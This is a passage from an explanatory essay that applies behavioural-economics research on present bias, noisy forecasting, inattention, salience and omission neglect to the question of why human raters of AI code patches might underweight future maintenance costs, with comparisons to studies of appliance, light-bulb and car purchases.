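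An annotator who doesn't care about the user would also produce noise rather than a preference for A. Patch B saves the user 8 hours overall. If each of the user's hours moves a patch's score by 0.1 points, the Bradley–Terry formula gives B a 69% chance of winning. If the annotator hardly cares and an hour moves the score by only 0.01 points, the chance is 52%. Indifference shrinks the effect of the 2 hours and the 10 hours by the same proportion, so it moves B's chance towards 50%.

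Annotators' beliefs about the user could be a bigger problem. An annotator who assumes that users want working code immediately and don't mind what happens next year may pick A for their sake. That would look like discounting in the data, and in a sense it is, but the impatience is that of the user the annotator imagines. Telling annotators what users actually want could change their picks without making anyone more patient.

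### The reviewer, who shares it

Code reviewers often have a stake on one side of the trade. Suppose that a reviewer who accepts patch B has to do the 2 extra hours personally, while a colleague will do the 10 hours of maintenance if the reviewer accepts A. Let a be the weight that the reviewer gives to an hour of the colleague's time compared with an hour of their own. Leaving out δ, the reviewer picks A if

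a × β × 10 < 2

This requires a to be below 0.2 without present bias, or below 0.22 with a β of 0.91. Present bias therefore changes the pick only for reviewers whose a is between those values. The pick depends far more on how much the reviewer cares about the colleague.

Someone who fits a discounting model to the reviewer's picks can estimate only the product of a and β, so a reviewer with an a of 0.15 and no present bias will look extremely impatient. This is close to the formula's original use. Ericson and Laibson trace it to Phelps and Pollak, who used it in 1968 to describe how one generation values the welfare of later generations. Economists later applied it to one person's present and future.

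Low values of a don't seem rare, at least among strangers. Kölle and Wenner also had their participants divide tasks between themselves and another person. When both people would work that same day and each task one took on spared the other one task, 32% of participants gave all of the work to the other person. The rest took on about 36% of the work on average. A colleague who can complain or return the favour would presumably get better treatment.

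Kölle and Wenner expected present bias to make people more selfish about work due today. If today's work bothers me more than I think it bothers you, I should promise to help next week and then back out when next week comes. People did take on less work when they decided again in week 2. The drop was 6.7% when both people would work in week 2, but it was 4.1% even when both would work in week 3, where present bias can't be the cause. The difference between the two drops is less than half a task and could easily be chance (p = 0.247).

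In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Kölle and Wenner reported the opposite. They described a substantial present bias in generosity, and said that people who were present-biased about their own work were also present-biased in their dealings with others. Neither finding holds in the 2021 version, which combines data from 110 people in a first study and 130 in a preregistered replication.

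When both people work on the same day, a β that applies equally to one's own work and the other person's cancels out, so this comparison can detect only a difference between the two. But β would still have its full effect on a reviewer who weighs their own work now against a colleague's work next year. The experiment included trades of this kind, with one person working in week 2 and the other in week 3, and Kölle and Wenner conclude from the whole set of trades that timing had relatively little effect on generosity. They suggest that people pay less attention to dates when they also have to think about who does the work.

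### One more minute of checking

So far we have assumed that the rater knows about the maintenance. But finding out about it takes work, which the rater has to do even if someone else will maintain the program. Ericson and Laibson describe a researcher who agrees to review a paper when the deadline is far away, then keeps putting it off because reading it is a slog now and the benefits come later. Checking a patch is similar, because the effort is immediate and the benefit comes later or goes to someone else.

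Let c be what one more minute of checking costs the rater in effort. Let p be the chance that this minute turns up a flaw, given that the rater has found nothing so far, and let V be what finding the flaw is worth to the rater. V can include a bonus, a better reputation, less maintenance for the rater and whatever satisfaction they get from helping the user. A rater without present bias checks for another minute if

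p × V > c

If the benefit comes later, a rater with present bias does so only if

β × p × V > c

(δ is close enough to 1 over a few days or weeks to leave out.)

Suppose that a minute of effort costs 50 cents and that finding a flaw is worth $10 to the rater. The rater has a 20% chance of finding one in the first minute. Since the rater looks in the most likely places first, the chance falls by a fifth with every further minute, to 16%, 12.8% and so on. A patient rater continues as long as the chance is above 5%, so for 7 minutes. A rater with a β of 0.9 continues only while it is above 5.6%, and stops after 6 minutes.

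| Rater | Smallest chance worth a minute | Minutes of checking | Chance of finding a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias, V = $10 | 5% | 7 | 57% |
| β = 0.9, V = $10 | 5.6% | 6 | 55% |
| β = 0.5, V = $10 | 10% | 4 | 47% |
| No present bias, V = $5 | 10% | 4 | 47% |
| No present bias, V = $2 | 25% | 0 | 0% |

With present bias as strong as the effort experiments found, the rater gives up one minute and about two percentage points. The rater's potential gain, V, has a much larger effect. Halving V has the same effect as a β of 0.5, and a perfectly patient rater with only $2 at stake doesn't check at all. V is probably lowest for the annotator, who gains from finding a maintenance problem only if somebody audits the ratings or if the annotator cares about the user. The user gets the whole benefit, and so has the strongest reason to check, but this is also where present bias can most clearly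 interfere.

Because β and V multiply each other, the time that a rater spends on an item can't tell us which of them is low.

The way annotators are paid can remove β from the decision to stop checking. Suppose an annotator works a fixed shift and earns a set amount per item. When they stop checking one item, they start the next, which takes about as much effort, so stopping gives them no rest. By checking for another minute, they lose only some of the pay for the next item. That pay arrives later, as does any reward for finding the flaw, so β shrinks both equally. If the lost pay is 50 cents a minute, the annotator stops after 7 minutes whether β is 1 or 0.5.

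If a study found that pay per item leads annotators to spend less time and do worse work, that would not be evidence of present bias, because a perfectly patient person would hurry too. Present bias becomes relevant if the annotator can stop early and go home, or if careful checking is more unpleasant than starting something new.

The answer also depends on how long "now" lasts, which Ericson and Laibson list as an open question. The effort experiments compared work today with work a week later. If the present lasts a whole day and the rater gets feedback the same afternoon, then both the effort and the benefit fall in the present, and β doesn't affect how the rater weighs them.

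A rater who stops early, for whatever reason, can miss immediate problems as well as deferred ones. Suppose that patch A also crashes whenever someone opens an empty file, and that it takes 7 minutes of reading to notice either the crash or the maintenance problem. A rater who stops after 6 minutes misses both, although the crash will happen this afternoon and the maintenance is a year away. Deferred problems may well take longer to find on average, because a rater can run a program today but can't run next year's changes to it. Raters who stop early would then miss more of them because they are harder to find, and would miss an immediate problem just as often if it were equally hard to find.

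Showing raters that maintenance will take 10 hours separates impatience about checking from impatience about maintenance. If raters discount the maintenance itself, they should give it too little weight even when they see the figure. If they only dislike checking, showing them the figure solves the problem because they don't have to look for it.

Nobody appears to have tested whether present bias makes people who rate AI outputs check less. Augenblick and colleagues' design could be adapted to test this. Raters would decide on Monday how many minutes to spend on each of Tuesday's items, then decide again when they sit down on Tuesday, and one of the two answers would be binding. A rater with little to gain from checking would choose a short time on both days, while a present-biased rater would choose a longer time on Monday than on Tuesday. Even a clear drop would not rule out that raters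 were too optimistic on Monday about how tired they would be the next day, an explanation Kölle and Wenner raise for their own results.

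## How can a patient person still underweight a future cost?

A patient rater who underestimates the cost of maintenance will look impatient. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that this can happen even when people make sensible estimates. Their example is a driver who sees a pothole in the distance, mistakes it for a small one and hits it. We wouldn't infer from this that the driver cared little about an impact a few seconds away. Gabaix and Laibson call such behaviour as-if discounting, because it looks like time preference but comes from poor foresight. They don't deny that present bias exists, and Laibson did much to establish the beta-delta model in the 1990s.

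### From a rough forecast to a discount curve

Suppose that patches like A need an average of 4 hours of maintenance a year later, with a standard deviation of 3 hours (a variance of 9). The rater knows this from experience, so it is their prior, meaning what they believe before looking at a particular patch.

The rater then reads the patch and imagines the work it will cause. This produces a forecast, s:

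s = u + error

Here u is the true cost, 10 hours for patch A. The errors are random and average zero, but any single forecast may be far off.

A sensible rater doesn't take such a forecast at face value. If it comes out above the usual cost, part of the excess is probably real and part is probably error. The best estimate therefore lies somewhere between the usual cost, μ, and the forecast:

estimate = μ + D × (s − μ)

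The weight D is the share of the variation in forecasts that comes from real differences between patches:

D = (variance of true costs) / (variance of true costs + variance of errors)

This is the slope we would get from a regression of true costs on forecasts. With no errors, D is 1 and the rater trusts the forecast completely. With huge errors, D is close to 0 and the rater falls back on the usual cost. (The formula is exact if costs and errors both follow a normal distribution. That allows a few negative costs, which we can ignore here.)

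The further away an event is, the harder it is to forecast. Gabaix and Laibson pay most attention to the case where the variance of the errors grows in proportion to the delay, t. If a is the error variance added per month divided by the variance of true costs, the weight becomes

D(t) = 1 / (1 + at)

This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, with a in place of k. Here a measures how quickly forecasts get worse with distance, relative to how much costs really vary, and it doesn't depend on how impatient the person is.

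Suppose each month of delay adds 0.9 to the error variance. Then a is 0.9/9, or 0.1 a month, and at 12 months D is 1/2.2, or about 0.45. Since the errors average out, a perfectly patient rater estimates patch A's 10 hours as 4 + 0.45 × 6, or 6.7 hours, on average.

For a patch with a true future cost of 1 hour, the average estimate is 4 − 0.45 × 3, or 2.65 hours. Estimates shift towards the usual cost, so raters overweight below-usual costs and underweight above-usual ones. Time preference can't explain the overweighting, because it shrinks every later cost towards zero.

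| True maintenance in a year | Counts as, with time preference (weight 0.45) | Counts as, with a noisy forecast (usual cost 4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.45 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 4 hours | 1.8 hours | 4 hours |
| 10 hours | 4.5 hours | 6.7 hours |

Gabaix and Laibson call the overweighting "anti-discounting". It occurs whenever the true value lies between zero and the usual value. They mostly set the usual value to zero, partly because good and bad events are both common. The two columns would then be identical. Zero is a less natural assumption for maintenance, since most code needs some maintenance and no code needs a negative amount.

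The overweighting also disappears in some comparisons. If the rater also has to guess patch B's maintenance, and judges it against the same usual cost, they will estimate it at 2.2 hours on average, though its true cost is zero. The estimated gap between the patches is then about 4.5 hours, the same as time preference with a weight of 0.45 would give. The usual cost raises both estimates by the same amount, so it cancels out of the difference. It still matters when a rater scores one output alone, or compares a guessed cost with one they can see.

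### Would a patient rater ever pick patch A?

With these numbers they wouldn't, since 6.7 hours is far more than the 2 hours that A saves now. More noise wouldn't change that, because the average estimate for A can't fall below 4 hours as long as the usual cost is 4 hours.

Noise can lead someone to pick A only if such patches are usually easy to maintain. Gabaix and Laibson's pothole figures show why. The driver loses 2 units by swerving, 1 by hitting a typical pothole, and 4 by hitting this one. Potholes vary little, with a variance of 1, but they are hard to judge from a distance, so the error variance is 9. D is therefore 0.1, and the average driver estimates the damage at 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.3 units. That is less than the 2 units lost by swerving, so the driver goes straight on.

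If patches usually need 1 hour of maintenance and D is again 0.1, the rater's estimate for patch A, which needs 10 hours, averages 1 + 0.1 × 9, or 1.9 hours. The rater picks A by a narrow margin. They still underweight the maintenance, but their choice is reasonable given what they know. On this account, underweighting should be worst where nearly all outputs are harmless and a few create a lot of later work.

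The shape of the discount curve depends on how the noise grows with delay. Suppose the noise is zero for present costs and the same for all future costs. D then drops once and stays constant, which gives the beta-delta model with δ equal to 1. An error variance of 1 hour squared, against a variance of 9 in true costs, gives a β of 0.9. That is close to the estimates from the effort experiments, so people who slightly misjudge how unpleasant next week's tasks will feel could produce this figure without any present bias. Exponential discounting is harder to get, because the error variance would have to grow exponentially. Gabaix and Laibson call the necessary assumptions "heroic".

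They also prove a result about a researcher who doesn't know that forecasts are noisy. The researcher sees how often people choose the earlier of two rewards and fits a standard statistical model of a discounter with random errors. In the base case, where the usual value is zero, the model predicts the choices perfectly even though nobody discounted anything. The fitted discount function equals D(t), apart from a rescaling if there is noise even in the present.

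### Experience, thinking time and commitment

Better forecasts should reduce as-if discounting even if the rater's attitude to time stays the same. Suppose a rater imagines next year's work four times, with independent errors, and takes the average. The error variance falls by three quarters, D at 12 months rises from 0.45 to 0.77, and the average estimate for patch A rises from 6.7 to 8.6 hours.

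Averaging forecasts works only if their errors are independent. Someone who has never maintained code may imagine the same trouble-free year four times, and averaging doesn't fix a mistake that every forecast shares. Gabaix and Laibson assume that forecasts are right on average, so their model describes people who know roughly what a future cost will be better than people who don't know about it.

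Several findings that they cite agree with the predictions:

- Monkeys given an abstract choice between earlier and later rewards on a screen behaved as if they discounted at 10% per second. In a foraging task with the same timing, they discounted very little.
- In an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, people who had to wait an hour before dividing up unpleasant work chose more patiently than people who decided immediately.
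- When Liebman and Luttmer explained to older workers how US state pensions grow if people claim them later, the share in work a year afterwards rose by four percentage points.

Each of these results has other possible explanations. An hour's wait, for example, could weaken a temptation as well as improve a forecast. The pension result is probably the least ambiguous, because the workers received facts, which shouldn't affect their time preference.

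A noisy forecaster can also reverse a preference as the rewards get closer. Suppose one reward is worth 10 units and another, arriving a year later, is worth 15. If a is 0.1 a month and the usual reward is zero, the average estimates are 1.4 and 1.8 when the first reward is five years away, so most people choose the larger reward. Once the first reward is available immediately, they see its full value of 10, but their average estimate of the second is only 6.8, so most of them switch to the first.

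A person with present bias who foresees such a switch may want to prevent it, for example by agreeing to pay a penalty if they change their mind. A noisy forecaster has no reason to, because the later decision is based on better information. Gabaix and Laibson point out that markets offer few products designed to restrict the buyer, and that people in experiments pay little or nothing for such restrictions. This doesn't rule out present bias, since people who don't realize they have it won't want restrictions either. With experience, someone with present bias should eventually notice the pattern and want to be restricted, whereas a noisy forecaster should discount less.

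### Discounting without any delay

In this model, people misjudge the future because it is hard to imagine. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tested whether people produce the same discount curve when there is no future to imagine.

They started with questions about money, such as how much a person would accept now instead of $42 in 12 months. For each question they wrote an "atemporal mirror", which uses the same numbers but has no delay. The mirror of this example offers "$42 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking leaves 96% of the amount. The person gets the money immediately, so the offer is worth exactly 42 × 0.96^12, or $25.73. Patience doesn't affect that value, and anyone who values the offer at a different figure risks losing money.

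The researchers gave 500 people 18 lists of mirror questions and 18 matching lists about delays, in random order. In the mirror questions, people undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times. If we read each shrinking as a month, the participants look very impatient over short delays and more patient over long ones, which is the hyperbolic pattern. The implied yearly discount rate fell 85% to 90% as fast in the mirror questions as in the delay questions.

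Enke and colleagues then fitted the beta-delta model to the mirror answers. They got the correct δ of 0.96 per step and a β of 0.85. In a study of delays, that β would count as evidence of present bias, but here it can only reflect mistakes in working out what the offers were worth.

The size and direction of people's errors on the mirrors tended to track how patient or impatient they looked in the matching delay questions. The correlation was 0.34 after the researchers removed the part due to everyone giving lower values for longer delays and more shrinkings. That leaves most of the variation unexplained, but answers to questions about time are noisy. The researchers note that people's answers to identical questions several months apart correlate about as strongly.

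Evidence from three other groups doesn't depend on mirrors. In the first, 645 people answered delay questions and said how sure they were that each answer reflected what the later payment was worth to them. They were less than fully sure 75% of the time, and they changed their answers to 60% of the questions they were asked twice. Discount rates declined only a tenth as strongly in answers with no sign of doubt or inconsistency as in the rest. Doubt was also linked to the hyperbolic pattern among 500 people who chose between real food-delivery vouchers. The last group, of 302 people, had 25 seconds to answer questions with payments or dates written as arithmetic problems, such as (4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)−12 for $40, and their answers were more hyperbolic.

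The main weakness of the comparison is that participants could win real money in the mirrors, while the delay questions were hypothetical. Enke and colleagues defend this by citing a review that found little systematic difference between real and hypothetical payments in such experiments.

Enke and colleagues' result doesn't straightforwardly confirm Gabaix and Laibson's model, because nobody has to forecast anything in a mirror. They say that models tied to the passage of time need reinterpreting to fit the result. One way is to attribute the noise to the calculation rather than to forecasting. Estimates would still move towards some middling value in the same way, and more steps would mean more noise.

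For the patches, the mirrors give another reason to distrust the hyperbolic row in the earlier table. Its k came from money questions with fairly short delays. Mistakes like those in the mirrors make people look too impatient at such delays, so this k may be too high. A rater looking at a patch doesn't do the arithmetic that the money questions involve and has no reason to make the same mistakes.

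### Moving both dates

Mistakes in the mirrors don't undermine every estimate of present bias. In a front-end delay design, a researcher asks people to compare a payment now with one in six months, then a payment in six months with one in twelve. Enke and colleagues found that difficult calculations make people insensitive to the length of the gap between payments. Because both gaps in this design are six months, comparing the two sets of answers largely avoids that problem.

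In the delay questions, moving both payments four or six months later lowered the implied yearly discount rate by 4.2 percentage points, as present bias predicts. The corresponding change in the mirrors raised the rate by 3.8 points, so calculation errors can't explain the drop and may even have made it smaller. The size of the drop was also unrelated to how unsure people felt. These data therefore still show present bias, though it is much weaker than the shape of the curve suggests.

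The effort experiments also kept the gap between the two workdays fixed, so they too can separate present bias from mistakes in combining known amounts and dates. But a front-end delay can't separate present bias from poor foresight, because noisy forecasters also switch to the earlier reward when it becomes immediate, as in the example with 10 and 15 units.

### Were the participants confused?

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) introduced the idea of a mirror, a sure payment described in a similar way to a lottery. For example, the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 pays 10% of $25 for certain. People overvalued both. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of choice under risk, explains the overvaluing of the lottery by the way people treat small probabilities, but this explanation doesn't apply to the mirror, which involves no probability. Oprea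 concluded that much of the behaviour the theory describes consists of mistakes caused by complexity.

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* and blamed the results on a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the remaining quarter, the median person valued the mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts. According to a post by one of the four on the research-methods blog Data Colada, about 21% of Oprea's participants gave answers such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

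The post also explains how careless answers could produce the result. Someone who picks a value at random will tend to land near the middle of the scale, which is too high for a 10% chance of $25 and too low for a 90% chance, a pattern that looks like prospect theory. If the same people are careless with both lotteries and mirrors, their answers to the two will also correlate.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the finding disappears only when the analysis both excludes the 75% who made errors and uses the median. Among people who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors still shows the pattern. This defence is fair but limited, because if the median person values the mirrors correctly, a minority must be responsible for much of the average.

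The argument about careless answers also applies to delays. Suppose someone picks a random value between $2 and $50 for each of "$50 shrunk once" and "$50 shrunk 84 times". The answers would average $26 for both, although the first is worth $48 and the second about $1.60. That is an extreme version of the hyperbolic pattern, and people who answered both kinds of question this way would also help produce the correlation between mirrors and delays.

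A larger test also produced evidence against mirrors for risk. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran several experiments with more than 4,000 people in total. They warn that participants may mistake a riskless task for a gamble because researchers deliberately make the two look alike. When they emphasised that the task involved no risk, or looked only at tasks that participants had understood, the usual patterns stayed strong in the gambles but became much weaker in the riskless versions.

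Bernheim and colleagues also criticise the use of low confidence as a sign of error. In their survey, people choosing between gambles often said they were unsure because they couldn't know what they would win. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question. About three quarters of those who gave this reason said that the uncertain outcome made it hard to know which choice was best. Enke and Graeber accept that low confidence alone doesn't prove a mistake, but they maintain their conclusion about hyperbolic discounting because it also rests on inconsistent answers, mirrors and deliberately harder questions.

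These critical experiments all concern risk, so we don't know how many people misunderstood the delay mirrors. If many did, the β of 0.85 overstates the error in ordinary questions about money. But people gave different answers to the same delay question more often than not, which shows that the error exists even without the mirrors. Whether the error comes from carelessness or real difficulty, part of the fitted discounting curve describes something other than a person's attitude to time.

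### A fraction of the cost

A rater who could estimate the maintenance accurately may still hardly think about it. Xavier Gabaix has a simple model of inattention, which he sets out in *Behavioral Inattention* (2019):

perceived cost = m × true cost

The number m ranges from 0, for someone who ignores the cost, to 1, for someone who counts all of it. If m is 0.15, the rater counts patch A's 10 hours as 1.5 and picks A to save 2 hours now.

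In the fuller version, the person fills the gap with a default value, d:

perceived cost = m × true cost + (1 − m) × d

This is the same as the average estimate in the forecasting model, with m in place of D and the default in place of the usual cost. If the rater assumes 4 hours unless they stop to think, then with m at 0.15 they treat patch A as taking 4.9 hours to maintain and pick B. So inattention leads the rater to pick A only if their default is low. A rater who doesn't think of maintenance at all has a default of zero.

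The formula has no date in it, so a rater with an m of 0.15 gives the maintenance the same weight whether it is due next week or next year. The date matters only if it affects attention, for example because people think less about things that are far off.

Very different groups of raters can also have the same average m. Suppose m averages 0.15 across 100 raters whose default is zero. If every rater has an m of 0.15, all pick A. If 15 raters consider the maintenance fully and 85 ignore it, 15 pick B. When the raters score patch A on its own, and each hour they perceive lowers the score by one point, the average score falls by 1.5 points in both groups. Someone who sees only the average would mistake the second group for raters who all consider the maintenance slightly.

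Gabaix's theory also explains where m comes from. People give more attention to a feature if it varies a lot and matters to the decision, and they may ignore it if the gain isn't worth the effort. A rater whose patches always need between 3 and 5 hours of maintenance can safely stop thinking about maintenance, but the same habit leads to a large error when a patch needs 40 hours. Most attempts to measure m have been in other settings, including purchases of cars and appliances with running costs.

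### What stands out

Salience can distort a choice even when the rater can see both figures. *Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) illustrates this with two wines that cost $10 and $20 in a shop, and $50 and $60 in a restaurant. The difference is $10 in both places, but in the shop the more expensive bottle costs twice as much, so the price stands out. In the restaurant the prices look similar, so the difference in quality stands out instead. The same person may therefore buy the cheaper wine in the shop and the more expensive one in the restaurant.

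In their model, a feature stands out if an option is far from the average of the available options, in proportion to its size. One measure they use is

salience = |x − average| / (x + average)

The person gives full weight to the more salient feature of each option and multiplies the less salient one by s, a number below 1.

Take two patches that are closer in total time than A and B. Patch C needs 2 hours now and patch D needs 4. The program will need 100 hours of maintenance next year anyway, and patch C adds 2.5 hours to that, so patch D is better overall by half an hour. Let s be 0.7.

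| How the rater sees next year's maintenance | What stands out | C counts as | D counts as | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a total: 102.5 hours or 100 hours | Work now | 2 + 0.7 × 102.5 = 73.75 | 4 + 0.7 × 100 = 74 | C |
| As extra work: 2.5 hours or 0 hours | Maintenance | 0.7 × 2 + 2.5 = 3.9 | 0.7 × 4 + 0 = 2.8 | D |

The facts are the same in both rows. An extra 2.5 hours looks small next to 100, while 4 hours of work now is twice as much as 2. When the display leaves out the shared 100 hours, the difference in maintenance looks larger than the difference in work now, and the choice changes. The date has no effect in either row.

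This mechanism is too weak to explain why a rater would pick patch A over patch B. Even if today's work stood out for both, the 10 hours would count as 7, and s would have to be below 0.2 for A to win. If the rater sees the maintenance as 10 hours against zero, the contrast favours B. Formal salience models can explain mistakes in close calls, or about costs that go unnoticed in a large total. The more obvious problem with patch A is that its maintenance doesn't appear on the screen at all, which is closer to inattention or missing knowledge.

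### Work that never comes to mind

A rater who knows something is missing can allow for it by assuming a typical cost or asking for more information. The psychologists David Sanbonmatsu and Frank Kardes studied the failure to notice missing information, which they call omission neglect. Someone who reads a product description that leaves out reliability may judge the product on its price and appearance, as if the description were complete. A prompt that draws attention to the gap tends to make people more cautious.

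A second version of Gabaix and Laibson's model helps to show why noticing the gap matters. Here the future consists of N separate parts, and the person manages to think about only n of them. They fill in the rest with average values, and the weight on the true cost becomes

D = n / N

Suppose maintenance consists of ten jobs, such as updating the tests and fixing whatever breaks when another program changes. Each job usually takes 0.4 hours, so all ten take 4 hours. With patch A each job takes 1 hour, and with a mild patch each takes 0.1 hours.

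| Rater | Patch A, true cost 10 hours | Mild patch, true cost 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks of all ten jobs | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Thinks of four and assumes the usual time for the other six | 6.4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Thinks of four and doesn't realize there are more | 4 hours | 0.4 hours |

The rater in the second row overweights the mild cost, as a noisy forecaster does. The rater in the last row shows omission neglect and perceives 40% of the cost in both cases. Time preference with a weight of 0.4 would produce the same result, so overweighting mild costs can be a sign of noisy forecasting but not of omission neglect. Gabaix and Laibson mention that people might be especially likely to overlook small or unpleasant events, which would make them too optimistic, but their model leaves this out.

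A longer delay may make the underweighting worse, because a person with a fixed amount of mental effort can think through fewer jobs the further away they are. Suppose imagining a job takes one unit of effort for each month of delay. A rater with 48 units can then imagine eight jobs six months ahead, four jobs a year ahead or two jobs two years ahead. If the rater ignores the jobs they haven't imagined (omission neglect), patch A's maintenance looks like 8, 4 and 2 hours at those delays, and beyond two years the rater picks A. The perceived cost is proportional to 1/t, which is a hyperbola, even though the rater would happily do 2 hours of work now to avoid 10 later if somebody listed all ten jobs.

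## Why do buyers underweight the running costs of cars and appliances?

Someone buying a refrigerator is in a similar position to someone rating an AI output. The buyer can see the finished product and its price, but the electricity bills come later. Economists have studied such purchases since the 1970s. They have told buyers the running costs to test whether lack of knowledge or inattention was the problem, and separately measured buyers' patience to see whether it predicts what they buy.

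### The discount rate implied by a purchase

An implicit discount rate is the yearly rate that would make a purchase sensible if the buyer knew every cost and weighed it correctly. Hausman (1979), in *Individual discount rates and the purchase and utilization of energy-using durables*, estimated one from 65 purchases of room air conditioners. He calculated what low-, medium- and high-efficiency units would have cost each household to buy and run, then fitted a statistical model to the households' choices. An extra dollar on the price deterred buyers about as much as an extra 23 cents a year in electricity.

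To turn this into a discount rate, Hausman spread the purchase price over the life of the machine:

yearly saving needed per extra $1 = r / ((1 + r) × (1 − (1 + r)^−q))

Here r is the discount rate and q is the number of years the machine lasts, which Hausman put at 9.94 on average. Suppose two air conditioners differ only in that one costs $100 more and uses less electricity. By his estimate, the average buyer finds them equally attractive if the more expensive one saves $23 a year, or about $230 over its life. For those savings to be worth only $100 today, r must be 26.4%. At a rate of 5%, saving about $12 a year would be enough.

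The calculation takes for granted that buyers know about the $23 and count all of it. Buyers who differ in what they know or expect can make the same choice:

| Buyer | Actual discount rate | Share of the saving they count | Years they expect to benefit | Saving they need on an extra $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 26.4% | 100% | 9.94 | $23 a year |
| Unaware or inattentive | 5% | 54% | 9.94 | $23 a year |
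| Expects to move house | 5% | 100% | 4.7 | $23 a year |

An economist who sees only the purchases will assign all three an implicit discount rate of 26.4%. The estimate also depends on how long the economist assumes the machines last. When Hausman allowed efficient models to last longer than the others, the rate fell to 14.8%.

Air conditioners use over a third of their owners' electricity in summer, so Hausman presumed that households made informed choices when buying them. He thought a high discount rate would surprise few economists, who had long suspected that people have poor foresight. But he also suggested a government campaign to explain the trade-off between purchase price and running costs, which would help only if some buyers didn't understand it.

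Hausman's estimated discount rates fell with income, from 89% in the lowest income group to 5.1% in the highest. He called both figures very uncertain, since the lowest group had only six households and the highest had three. Even if the difference were reliable, impatience might not be the cause. Credit cards charged 18% in most states at the time, so a buyer who had to borrow the extra $100 would have a good reason to want a large saving.

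Gately (1980), in a comment on Hausman's article, found implicit rates of 45% to 300% for refrigerators. If a refrigerator lasts ten years, then by Hausman's formula these buyers wanted each extra $100 they spent on one to save between $32 and $75 a year. The rates probably also reflect differences in the products and in what buyers know about them. The two studies covered different buyers, but refrigerator buyers are unlikely to be so much less patient than air conditioner buyers.

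### Telling people what a light bulb costs to run

*Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) reports an online experiment with a nationally representative US sample. Participants had $10 to spend on either one compact fluorescent bulb or a packet of four incandescent bulbs. Both normally sold for about $4, but the fluorescent bulb lasts longer and uses a quarter of the electricity. People made 15 choices at different prices, read two screens of information and then made 15 more. The researchers carried out one of the 30 choices for real.

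The treatment group read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one. The control group read facts about lighting unrelated to running costs. The cost information raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb by an average of $2.30. When the prices were equal, 77% of the treatment group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group.

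So some people had been underweighting the cost of electricity. Surveys after the experiment suggest this was partly because they didn't know how much they could save. Their guesses about the savings varied widely, and the median guess was higher in the treatment group. Allcott and Taubinsky contrast this with earlier research on sales taxes, where information seemed to work by drawing attention to the tax.

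Even after people received the information, most of the $40 saving had little effect on what they would pay. Beforehand, they would pay an average of $2.90 more for the fluorescent bulb than for the incandescent packet. The information raised this by $2.30 to just over $5, for a saving of about $5 a year over eight years. If discounting were the only reason people would pay so little extra, the implicit discount rate would have to be over 90%.

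Some of the gap comes from the bulbs. Fluorescent bulbs take time to warm up and contain mercury, and many people prefer incandescent ones. But Allcott and Taubinsky found that an unusually large share of the treatment group valued the two packets almost equally. If these people had counted the full saving, their dislike of fluorescent bulbs would have had to be worth almost exactly $40, a strange coincidence. More likely, neither the saving nor the drawbacks mattered much to them.

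Buyers may have expected to break or discard the bulb early. They may also have had what the researchers call a bias toward concentration, which means giving less weight to a benefit when it arrives in many small pieces. Forty dollars over eight years is about 42 cents a month. Ten hours of maintenance could be easy to dismiss for the same reason if they come as forty 15-minute interruptions.

Allcott and Taubinsky also ran an experiment in four home-improvement stores. Research assistants approached customers in the lighting aisle and showed a random half of them the running costs of the bulbs they planned to buy. Among the 793 customers in the analysis, the information raised the share who bought fluorescent bulbs by only 0.4 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 5.8. An extra discount of about 63 cents a bulb raised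 the share by about 10 points, so the customers were still open to changing their minds.

The stores already had displays about electricity use, so the control group may have known the costs. Alternatively, people may have found the figures harder to remember and use in an aisle with hundreds of products. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the second is right, telling people about a cost doesn't ensure that they consider it when they choose.

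### Telling car buyers about fuel

Allcott and Knittel (2017), in *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?*, tried the same approach with a much larger purchase. They recruited shoppers at seven Ford dealerships and through an online panel, and asked them which cars they were considering and how much they drove. They then showed the treatment group the yearly and lifetime fuel costs of those cars, based on each person's driving. To make the costs vivid, the researchers compared them with other purchases, such as 8.7 tickets to Hawaii. Months later, they asked what people had bought. The final samples were 375 buyers from the dealerships and 1,489 from the panel.

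Many shoppers misjudged how the fuel costs of their two leading candidates compared. About 45% of those at the dealerships and 59% of those online gave the same fuel cost for both cars, although the cars had different fuel ratings. Another 8% in each group got the order wrong. Some of these mistakes probably came from rounding, but the sums were substantial. The two cars' fuel costs differed by an average of $523 a year at the dealerships and $245 online.

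The information had no detectable effect on the average fuel economy of the cars people bought. Allcott and Knittel could rule out, with 90% confidence, that it led more than about 6% of buyers to switch from the less to the more fuel-efficient of their two cars.

Information changed little even though people knew little, partly because their mistakes didn't all go in the same direction. The median online shopper estimated the fuel cost of their first-choice car almost perfectly, and the median dealership shopper overestimated it by 20%, but individual answers were often far off. Correcting such errors can push one buyer towards an economical car and another towards a less economical one, leaving the average unchanged. The result counts against the idea that buyers consistently underestimate fuel costs, but it doesn't show that they know them.

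This can't be the whole explanation. Allcott and Knittel also computed how much of the difference between two cars people noticed:

share noticed = (difference in estimated fuel costs) / (difference in actual fuel costs)

If two cars cost $1,200 and $1,500 a year to fuel, and a shopper guesses $1,250 and $1,400, the shopper perceives $150 of the $300 difference, a share of 0.5. The median share was zero in both groups. Someone who thinks two cars cost the same to run gives the real difference no weight, so correcting that mistake should make them more likely to choose the economical car.

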